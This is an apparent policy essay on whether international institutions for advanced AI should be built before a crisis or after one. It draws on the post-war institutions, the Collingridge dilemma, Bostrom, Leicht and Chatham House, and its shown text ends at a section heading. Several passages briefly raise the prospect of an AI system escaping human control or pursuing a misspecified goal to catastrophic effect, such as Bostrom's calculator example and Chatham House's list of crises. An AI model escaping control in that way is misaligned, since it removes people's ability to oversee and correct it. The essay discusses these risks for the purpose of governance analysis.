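# Designing institutions for transformative technology before a crisis: the post-war record and the case of advanced AI

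## What designing "in advance" can mean

International institutions are lasting sets of rules and decision procedures among states, with or without an organisation to run them. Many of those that still govern war, money, trade and air travel date from the 1940s. Their founders had lived through the Depression and the collapse of the League of Nations, and much of their work was finding and correcting what had gone wrong. When 44 Allied countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944 to plan the post-war economy, they wanted to avoid repeating the policy mistakes of the 1920s and 1930s, according to Almendron's *Renew the Bretton Woods System*. This is backward-looking design, which starts from the faults of an earlier institution or the causes of a past disaster.

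Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the method will not work for the most advanced systems, because the political, social and technical conditions that an institution for such systems would have to handle do not exist yet, so there is no record of failure to correct. These writers favour anticipatory design, which starts from the conditions that people expect. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts power within society, calls for a move from "reactive crisis management toward proactive institutional design". The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, quotes a similar complaint from a book by Matthijs Maas, who finds that responses to AI often rest on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". Other writers reply that states build institutions only after a crisis, or that nobody can foresee enough about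 a new technology to design well for it.

Few post-war bodies are in dispute. The League of Nations preceded them, and *A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes it as a first attempt to pool national sovereignties to deal with war.

| Year | Body | What it does or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | League of Nations | A permanent assembly and council of states for settling disputes and deterring war; it dissolved in 1946 |
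| 1944 | International Monetary Fund | Lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and oversees the monetary system |
| 1944 | World Bank | Lends for reconstruction and development |
| 1944 | Convention on International Civil Aviation | Common rules for flights between countries, with an organisation to maintain them |
| 1945 | United Nations (UN) | Handles threats to peace through a Security Council in which five permanent members hold a veto, and much else through other organs |
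| 1947 | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | Rules for lowering barriers to trade; the World Trade Organization took over its work in 1995 |

The years are those in which states agreed the founding text, except for the League, where 1920 is the year it began work.

### Drafting, adoption and aim

Designing an institution "in advance" can mean that somebody drafts it early, that states adopt it early, or that it is designed for a future condition instead of in response to a past failure. An institution can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. According to *Research note on the UN Charter* by van der Merwe and Hadshar, US State Department officials began planning the United Nations in 1939, six years before fifty states signed its Charter, but the officials had the past failure of the League of Nations in mind.

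A long gap between drafting and adoption is not unusual. The United States had a complete draft of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, uses that case to argue for "off-the-shelf" treaties on AI. Governments would settle the scope, the main obligations and the means of implementation now, and leave formal approval and the hardest disputes over enforcement and sovereignty for later.

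Such a draft binds nobody in the meantime, whereas a conditional commitment binds the states that adopt it, because they promise now to act in a stated way if a stated event occurs. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* groups conditional commitments with treaties and organisations created beforehand, and calls them all "a priori international governance". The label is convenient, but the promises it covers vary greatly in what they demand of governments. A government gives up almost nothing politically by writing a draft, but it may give up a great deal by making a binding promise.

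Separating adoption from the rest also resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, Chesterman writes in a review that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". Yet that same year, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to start building an international AI agency before any catastrophe. The two views are compatible because a historical pattern does not settle what governments ought to do, though it does make the advice harder to follow. Chesterman and Hall hope to overcome this difficulty with a coalition of committed states that would begin without waiting for the United States and China.

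Whether an institution comes in advance also depends on which event it has to precede. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915; states banned their use in 1925 but did not agree a comprehensive ban on the weapons themselves until 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear arms, came twenty-three years after Hiroshima. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares these intervals with the time available for AI, assuming that rules for the most powerful systems would have to be in place before anyone deploys them. The paper adds the fair caution that the arms-control intervals are matters of record, while the time available for AI is a conjecture. The 1968 treaty came after the first use of the bomb, but it did precede any nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

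### Transformative AI, lock-in and policy windows

These writers are most concerned with AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, usually called transformative AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), an early research agenda for the field, takes the idea from Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, who wrote in 2016 of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. This defines the technology by its effects and leaves open which capabilities would produce them, so Dafoe advises attention to a broad range of capabilities. The definition cannot serve as a treaty's trigger, because nobody can confirm a change on that scale until some of it has happened. Inspectors can, however, measure computing power or run a test on a model.

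Lock-in is the tendency of early choices to become too hard to change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists places where AI could become locked in, including infrastructure, financial obligations, organisational routines and labour markets, and defines anticipatory governance as the capacity to steer before that happens. Dafoe also gives a political reason for moving early, which is that the stakes are still low. For instance, governments might commit now to redistributing future wealth, while nobody knows who will hold it.

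But institutions get locked in too. States have left the UN Charter largely unaltered since 1945, as van der Merwe and Hadshar note. An institution founded early to keep a technology steerable may entrench its own mistakes, and anyone arguing for early adoption has to account for that risk.

A policy window is a short period in which governments can adopt a change that was politically impossible before. Crises open many of these windows. Chatham House describes "focusing events", rare and highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, hold attention and weaken those who would otherwise block a change. The window closes as attention moves elsewhere and opponents regroup.

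A window for action can open without a disaster. Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race in warship building that had continued for years after the First World War. On Leicht's account, reasonable argument had achieved nothing, and the window opened when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more naval power. A new technology may have the same effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons that AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, concludes that transformative technologies can make ambitious proposals viable for a short time, though most of the proposals fail. Evidence that states seldom act on foresight alone therefore does not show that they need a disaster, since financial pressure may be enough.

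### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the best-known obstacle to designing early in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to Morozov's *The Collingridge Dilemma* (2012), the book set the tone for many later debates. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about those effects and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge observed that one or both of these conditions are often missing. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

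Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal argument:

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. If they predict, they fail, because early predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, they fail, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore they fail either way.

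Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could anticipate air pollution, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Later generations could see all of this but found it very hard to change.

The second premise holds because young technologies are still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that their effects appear only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into economic life. Insiders are just as likely to misjudge them. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The pair built their aeroplane two years later.

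The third premise rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, link this to the economic idea of lock-in. They also point to other causes that Collingridge named. Competition between firms or states narrows the options anyone will consider, and experts defend the projects that employ them.

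Collingridge thought control was still possible, but not through better forecasting. Decisions about a new technology are decisions under ignorance, in which people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Collingridge's remedy is to choose options that are inexpensive to correct. People must be able to discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, the mistake must do little damage, and the damage must be quick to repair. In practice this means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, it also means choosing projects with low fixed costs. The signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge looked for these signs in cases including nuclear power, system-built tower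 blocks and the US space shuttle.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money. A developer has to decide how much of it to buy, and a sensible decision depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. If ignorance is total, Croy argues, a developer has no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other.

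Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that ignorance is seldom total. Nobody in 1990 could predict every consequence of a switch to electric cars, but people could forecast them far more accurately than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the consequences of the automobile. When knowledge is partial, it makes sense to keep some correctable options among those under development, without requiring every option to be correctable. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a matter of degree that depends on how much designers can foresee, and about which features of the technology.

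Collingridge wrote about technology, but his test also applies fairly well to treaties. A treaty that takes decades to negotiate, and that its members can amend only by unanimous consent, is hard to correct, much like a nuclear power station. A narrow agreement with a review date is closer to what Collingridge had in mind. But finding mistakes and undoing them cannot work for harms that nobody can repair, such as human extinction, which Dafoe lists among the risks from advanced AI. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's answer was that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. For AI, that advice applies as much to which systems to build as to how to write the rules.

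### Where the positions part

The dispute rests on whether the founders of the 1940s really designed their institutions by looking back at past events. Evidence that they looked ahead would weaken the historical claim, but it would support the advice to design in advance, because it would show that states can do so.

A separate question is whether states will agree to bind themselves before any harm has occurred. Chatham House holds that international regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone". That wording allows for exceptions, and the conditions that produced them might be worth copying.

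Even if states are willing to sign an agreement, its designers may not be able to foresee enough to make it worth signing. They could misjudge the technology, or get it right and misjudge the politics around it.

If founders can make an institution easy to amend, a wrong guess in its first design does limited damage, and much of the case against designing early no longer holds. But easy amendment might also let a powerful member loosen the rules as soon as they start to constrain it.

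Those who would wait for a crisis need to show that it would produce good institutions, not just quick ones. Chatham House has doubts about reaching agreement without a crisis, but in its reading, past crises have often produced some kind of governance without reliably producing good governance. It thinks the difference has depended heavily on what people had prepared beforehand.

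## The case for building institutions before the harm

### When the first error may be final

Governments have learned from past disasters because their societies recovered and could apply the lessons. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human habits of dealing with danger come from repeated events such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and people cannot necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of experience with other dangers.

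One danger on Bostrom's list is a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine that is far more intelligent than people and pursues a goal its makers specified wrongly. In his example, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

The case for early institutions that follows from this has roughly six steps:

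1. Some future technologies could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers.
2. The first such disaster may come without a smaller one that would alert governments in time.
3. Governments that act only after a disaster may therefore act too late.
4. No country can prevent these disasters alone, and existing international institutions grew out of other dangers.
5. Institutions that states create in advance could lower the risk.
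6. Therefore states should create such institutions before any harm occurs.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Humanity by definition never recovers from an existential disaster, but a smaller accident could come first, killing thousands of people and still leaving governments time to respond. Bostrom doesn't count on such a warning because the first visible demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". That is more plausible for some technologies than for others. Bostrom accepts that imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Someone who expects AI to cause a series of moderate accidents first could accept the other premises and still prefer to wait to build institutions.

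The fifth premise is also open to doubt. Bostrom conceded that people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it happened anyway. His list of dangers also includes "something unforeseen", which an institution designed around the other entries might not cover. And if states failed to agree, Bostrom thought a powerful country or coalition might have to act alone, in the last resort by force. Few governments that favour early treaties would welcome that conclusion, though it rests on much the same premises as the case for those treaties.

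Two decades later, OpenAI applied the argument to the successors of its own products. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, says "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive". They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They mainly proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers release their systems. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily, then individual countries would, and the international body would come later.

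The three also wanted the leading projects to coordinate, either by joining a project that major governments set up or by agreeing to limit how fast capability grows each year. They wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold, which included everything OpenAI was selling at the time. They called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted they did not yet know how to design it.

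### Promises made while the stakes are low

Dafoe's case for moving early would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. The proposal to share future wealth relies partly on nobody knowing yet who will hold it, which bargaining theorists call a veil of uncertainty. Dafoe gives two other reasons why governments might agree now to terms they would later refuse. People give less weight to costs far in the future, and extra money matters less to the very rich, so a future winner could give up a share without much sacrifice.

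Dafoe adds that a long-term plan could make cooperation easier today if it assured powerful governments and companies that their interests were safe. He treats present and future problems as largely the same. Like an AI company now, an international AI coalition would need a commitment to the common good and some way of proving to its members that it was well run. People could therefore test arrangements on a small scale before much depended on them. But a promise that is easy to make may also be easy to abandon once it becomes hard to keep, so much depends on how binding the early commitment is.

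In 2018, people who wanted to build the right principles into institutions early had also not worked out what those principles were. Dafoe's agenda has three parts, on the technology, the politics of AI and the ideal form of governance. Dafoe describes the third as the least developed, both in the document and among researchers generally.

Dafoe was blunter in a 2020 essay on the purpose of such research, predicting that any attempt to write a blueprint for international control many years ahead "is almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see why the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the character of individual officials, none of which Wells could have foreseen. Dafoe still thought planning worthwhile, because it produces people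 who understand the problem and whom decision-makers trust. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from benefits like these, and the rest from the written answers. This supports preparing early more than it supports adopting a treaty early.

### Change faster than institutions can learn

Bostrom's argument applies only to disasters from which humanity never recovers. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that learning from mistakes could also fail because events come too quickly. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

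The argument starts from a difference in growth rates. Worldwide human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run each model falls about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would start to rise far faster than it ever has.

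To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. β is set at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

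With these values, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress requires an immediate 21.5-fold rise in research effort. Sustaining that pace for ten years then requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year, because ideas get harder to find. Including the initial jump, effort must rise roughly 620-fold over the decade. The paper's conservative projection is that research effort will grow ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which in its model would produce more than three hundred years of progress at today's rate.

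Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the research effort required, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, however, they consider an alternative equation in which each additional researcher adds much less. The same ten million-fold increase then produces only slightly more than a tenfold acceleration, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". No historical data cover an increase of that size, so the choice between the equations is largely a matter of judgement. The argument about institutions can still hold if the acceleration is much smaller, since a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would struggle to keep up even if progress only doubled in speed.

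MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all form within eight months, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. The compression matters because people would still think and negotiate at the same speed as before. It would be more like living through an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

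Early work matters most for problems that will arrive before a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, and for solutions that will no longer be available afterwards. Their examples of such solutions are agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions. They don't conclude that governments must settle everything now, because such a superintelligence could help to solve some problems later.

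### The conditions a design would have to anticipate

Matthijs Maas's book, which Chesterman reviewed, considers the technology's surroundings as well as the technology itself. According to LawAI's summary of the book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, designers must account for changes in how people use AI, changes that AI brings about in international law, and political changes among the bodies that already deal with AI. Otherwise, many approaches will be "too static". Maas does not offer a blueprint. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he points out that effective governance need not take the form of one worldwide treaty, and that the political conditions for governing technology have shifted suddenly in the past.

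Between them, these writers expect several conditions to differ from those the bodies of the 1940s depend on. The first is the power of companies. The United Nations and the International Monetary Fund have states as members, and their rules reach a company only through the government with authority over it. That arrangement works if governments know what their companies are doing and are willing to stop them. Chesterman, who faults Maas for leaving unclear who is supposed to act, notes that in AI a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, so this is a difference of degree. Still, it means a body made up only of governments could depend on the companies it oversees for most of its technical knowledge.

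Speed is a second condition. A conventional treaty needs its subject to stay recognisable while states negotiate, ratify and amend the text. Maas mentions that the United States revised its definition of a supercomputer six times in about a decade, raising the threshold more than four hundredfold between 1991 and 2001. A threshold for AI could instead become too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If a treaty covered only training runs above a fixed amount of computation, then two years later a developer could match the performance of a model trained at that threshold with about a ninth of the computation, and the treaty would not apply.

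The institutions of the 1940s also depend on human officials and experts. If AI does much of the world's research and administration, a body that relies on committees will fall behind the people it regulates unless it uses AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start testing AI tools for negotiation and advice now, and to remove rules that make such tools needlessly hard to use. Even with these tools, they expect human judgement and fixed institutional schedules to slow decisions down. Designers would have to settle which decisions a person must still make, and the UN Charter offers no guidance on this.

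The distribution of power is another reason to build institutions early. Giving five states a veto in the Security Council makes most sense when several powers are each strong enough to wreck an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a government or company that controls superintelligence might become strong enough to ignore everyone else. It would then have little reason to accept limits, so they want power-sharing agreements made beforehand. They also propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

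That advice conflicts with another concern. Dafoe finds it plausible that a race to build advanced AI is more dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, because each has more reason to neglect safety. If so, the leaders should perhaps stop their capabilities from spreading. An institution that disperses AI to prevent domination might make the race more dangerous, while one that restricts it might help create the dominant power. None of these writers resolves the conflict, and an institution's designer would have to decide which danger is greater.

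Finally, inspectors can't count AI systems as they count warheads, because a trained model is a set of numbers that people can copy. Dafoe expects states to cooperate more readily when they can check compliance easily and quickly, and when a cheat would need a long time to gain an advantage. He thought AI less promising than other fields on both points. For now, the largest training runs need large amounts of chips and electricity, so OpenAI suggested tracking those. This check weakens as training gets cheaper, at least for any fixed level of capability.

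### Old models and new conditions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four bodies based on the general case. Its eleven authors, including Dafoe, came from universities and AI companies. The paper named the older organisations that each proposal resembles, so readers can see how much of the design is new.

| Proposed body | Main work | Older models |
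|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN climate panel (IPCC) and similar panels on biodiversity and ozone |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The civil aviation organisation (ICAO), the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering |
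| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and an Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out large-scale research on making AI reliable and hard to misuse | The physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER |

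The Commission is mostly copied from the climate panel, but Ho and colleagues want its experts to agree on some dangers early enough for states to act before those dangers materialise. It would also have far less research to draw on. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the climate panel's most recent assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They concede that the pace of change may call for smaller and less formal panels, which implies that the model they copied may be too slow.

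The Governance Organization would check new things. Some observers have suggested inspecting large data centres, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might let inspectors examine training runs without learning a country's secrets. It could persuade countries to comply by a method already used in aviation. Countries close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification, and they could restrict imports of AI in the same way. To deal with the problem of speed, Ho and colleagues suggest partnerships with faster expert bodies and quicker ways of setting standards, but they do not design a procedure.

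Only the Collaborative directly addresses concentrated power. If a neutral coalition had its own advanced AI, countries that fell behind would have less to fear, and the coalition could offer access to its systems as a reward for accepting safety rules. Yet the most ambitious precedent, from the 1940s, was only a plan. The Collaborative also revives the conflict over spreading AI, since any system powerful enough to protect its members could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states that are likely to misuse it, which would make the coalition safer but less neutral.

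The Safety Project borrows its design from CERN, but the power of companies could undermine it. CERN's member states own the machines that its physicists use, whereas AI safety researchers would need access to models that belong to private developers, who may fear that outsiders will copy their systems. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good. Ho and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

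Ho and colleagues took parts from existing organisations and fitted them to a danger they expected, whereas backward-looking design starts from a past failure and corrects it. Borrowing in this way saves time and gives diplomats something familiar to discuss, but the parts may depend on conditions that no longer hold. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that proposals modelled on organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations instead of founding new ones, and the United States has moved towards agreements that are not legally binding. A design that anticipates the technology correctly could still fail if it assumes that states are as willing to create institutions as they were in the 1940s.

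## The case that institutions follow crises

Proposals for AI institutions usually focus more on what a new body would do than on why powerful governments would agree to create it. Writers who think institutions follow crises start with governments' motives. In their view, governments can understand a danger for years without acting, then act in a crisis because refusing to cooperate has suddenly become worse for them than cooperating.

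### What wars did for institution-builders

The pattern is clearest after major wars. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) identifies 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as the years when states remade the basic rules of international politics. In each case a war had destroyed the old order and left the winner with a "windfall" of power. The winner could use this power to dominate other states, could withdraw, or could try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states would accept.

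Institutions make that last choice possible. Weaker states fear that the winner will bully or abandon them, so they will accept rules that favour the winner if the same rules also restrain it. The winner gives up some immediate gains in return for an arrangement that stays favourable for longer. Ikenberry expects this bargain to work best when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies, because democracies can make commitments that others trust. Conditions in 1945 suited it better than those in 1815 or 1919, which helps explain why the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods bodies, the United Nations and NATO within a few years.

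The military historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book, found its central argument "hardly original" and thought the book did more to defend a theory than to rethink the history. The small number of cases is a larger problem. There are only five in three and a half centuries, and they are the biggest reorderings on record, so smaller institutions may not need anything like a world war to form.

Ikenberry's theory also fits AI less well than it first appears to. In the theory, war matters because it redistributes power. Although an AI failure that froze the world's banks would frighten governments, it might leave the United States and China about as strong as before, and neither would have new power to trade for rules. But a country that took a commanding lead in AI would gain that power without any disaster.

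### Who "we" are

Chesterman draws the lesson for AI more bluntly. There would have been no League of Nations without the First World War and no United Nations without the Second, and nuclear and chemical arms control followed the first use of the weapons. But these are all cases in which an institution did appear, and Chesterman gives two others that complicate the rule. States acted swiftly to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, which suggests that a crisis may not always be necessary. They have struggled to act at all on climate change, even though the science is fairly clear and the harm is already under way, so a crisis is not enough. It would be easier to defend the claim that a new institution usually needs a crisis than Chesterman's claim that it "requires" one.

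Chesterman's other objection, which does not depend on the history, is that showing humanity needs an institution does not show that anybody able to build one would gain by doing so. Maas's book on AI governance uses the word "we" more than 400 times but, as Chesterman points out, never mentions an architect. When UN members discussed AI at their Summit of the Future in 2024, they had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. They promised to bring their own digital laws into line with human rights law by 2030, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

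Governments can still act forcefully when they choose to. Chesterman's example is American export controls on advanced chips, which restrict who can build the most capable systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the trained weights of some models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, though it kept and adapted the controls on chips. The government had the same power under both presidents, but its use depended on who held office. Anyone designing an institution therefore has to name the government or company that would create it and explain what that creator would get in return.

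### Why the powerful would refuse

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in March 2025 that the governments that matter would not sign an international agreement on AI. The United States, Leicht reasoned, can regulate AI at home if it wants to, because it has most of the leading developers and controls much of the supply of chips. It might want other countries' help with manufacturing or military bases, but it does not need their help to do more about AI. A plan led by China would fail without strong American backing, since any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. Both powers would also have to let outsiders check compliance, which could expose the weights and training methods they most want to keep secret. Countries such as Britain and Germany have little leverage over the United States or China, which may suspect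 them of using safety rules to catch up.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the same American rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht argues that these governments would have fought hard over their places if they had thought AI vital to their security. They may also have held back because they guessed, correctly, that the next administration would drop the rule. Still, governments that value AI so differently will not accept the same sacrifices to control it.

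Governments would also reopen what they had already agreed. Treaties take years to negotiate, and meanwhile governments keep discovering that AI is more important than they had thought. Each discovery changes what they fear and what they hope to gain, so a treaty that begins with deepfakes and copyright could be about military power by the final round. It can also move the subject from one ministry to another, or from technical officials to heads of government who have no stake in the earlier compromises. Leicht saw this happen in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which almost failed.

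Leicht concludes that meaningful *a priori* governance, established before powerful AI, is close to impossible. The alternative is *a posteriori* governance, which states adopt in response to such systems or their effects. It could follow an attack with an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue states, an arms race that becomes too expensive, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. Leicht expects many small agreements of this kind, most of them negotiated by political leaders at emergency summits.

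An agreement can be made "in response" to a technology before that technology causes a catastrophe. Leicht counts the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as *a posteriori*, even though its purpose was preventive, because the danger of nuclear weapons was already plain. By that standard, a treaty prompted by a powerful AI system could be *a posteriori* even if the system had not yet hurt anyone.

Events in 2026 partly support this view. In April, Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos, whose implications for cybersecurity alarmed officials. The Trump administration had until then firmly favoured innovation over regulation, but Mythos "altered the calculus", according to Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). The administration then arranged voluntary government scrutiny of leading models before release. By September, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the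 top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

That weakens Leicht's view that America has no reason to talk, but it supports the claim that governments change their minds suddenly. It also shows that the theory is vague about what counts as a crisis. If the unveiling of a model counts, almost any agreement can be said to have followed a crisis. Anyone testing the theory needs to define a crisis beforehand.

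### Preparing for the wrong day

The Chatham House paper of March 2026 largely agrees with Leicht's pessimistic view and adds that governments devote far fewer resources to AI than the major laboratories do. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than those laboratories spend in a week. Governments also lack a trusted way to determine what AI systems can do, so they could not easily agree that somebody had broken a rule.

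The paper describes several possible crises, one of which could set off another. A chain of AI failures could freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons could misidentify a target and start a conflict, or a system could escape human control. Criminals or terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen. Several large AI providers might also fail together, causing banking, health care and food distribution to fail too.

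Some of these would make agreement easier than others. Chatham House thinks agreement is most likely when the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers alike, so that none can treat it as a rival's misfortune. It also helps if the crisis strikes a field such as finance, where experts already have authority and international bodies exist. Loss of control of an AI system might not meet several of these conditions, particularly if the developer and its government disputed what had happened.

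The preparations involve far more than treaty drafting, and companies and public bodies would have to do much of the work.

| Who | What Chatham House wants them to prepare |
|---|---|
| Governments | Draft agreements with "red lines" for unacceptable risks; emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits; private channels to other capitals |
| AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models | A formal role in emergencies, stable funding, and teams of experts that can work across borders |
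| International organisations | Emergency procedures within their existing mandates; help for poorer countries |
| AI companies | Ways to shut down or restrict a model quickly; emergency contact with governments; agreed roles during a crisis |
| Policy institutes and civil society | Exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis |

The off-the-shelf treaties would have a fixed core and separate modules, so that governments could choose the modules that suited the emergency. Existing bodies would do as much of the monitoring and enforcement as possible. An organisation can also prepare its own procedures without a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a shock caused by AI.

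Chatham House calls all this "explicitly second-best" to agreement ahead of time. But it would still need a good deal of early cooperation. States would have to agree on the main obligations while drafting, although the paper describes them as deadlocked. Legislatures would have to pass the emergency powers, and companies would have to build shutdown controls that their competitors might skip. Much of the list is anticipatory design on a smaller scale and will meet some of the same resistance.

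### Draft now, adopt later

The reasoning behind this strategy resembles a theory of domestic politics. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects reach the US government's agenda. He described three streams that run largely independently: problems that demand attention, policies that specialists have been working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three. Specialists seldom have time to invent a solution once a window opens, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones they had ready.

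Policy windows also differ in size. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened one for people worried about advanced AI, but Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that it had been too small for their ambitions. Some windows are easier to predict. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected a brief one in the United States just after the midterm elections of November 2026.

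Kingdon was writing about a single government. An international agreement is much harder because it needs policy windows to open in several capitals at once, which explains why Chatham House emphasizes harm that falls evenly across countries. A disaster confined to one country might produce a strict national law but no treaty.

Leicht therefore advises preparing many narrow proposals instead of one grand design. Each should use the language of the field it touches, such as labour or security policy, and should still be useful if governments adopt only part of it or choose a different method of enforcement. Leicht wants proposals that leaders could pick up at "a 2am top-level crisis meeting". Experts could also brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they understand the subject before they have to host talks.

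Chesterman's review offers no such programme, but the rules it finds missing would suit one because each could be a short, separate agreement. The main gap is an agreed set of red lines, especially against AI that people could not control or contain. Chesterman would add a minimal transparency rule so that investigators could always trace a system's actions to a person, company or state.

The drawback of narrow drafts is that which ones governments take up depends on the crisis. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, governments might adopt good rules on cyberattacks and none on loss of control. Leicht accepts that some issues may never get an international agreement for this reason. Drafts also become outdated, especially those that set a technical threshold, so someone has to keep revising them, perhaps for years, with no sign that anyone will use them.

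### The reply from those who would build first

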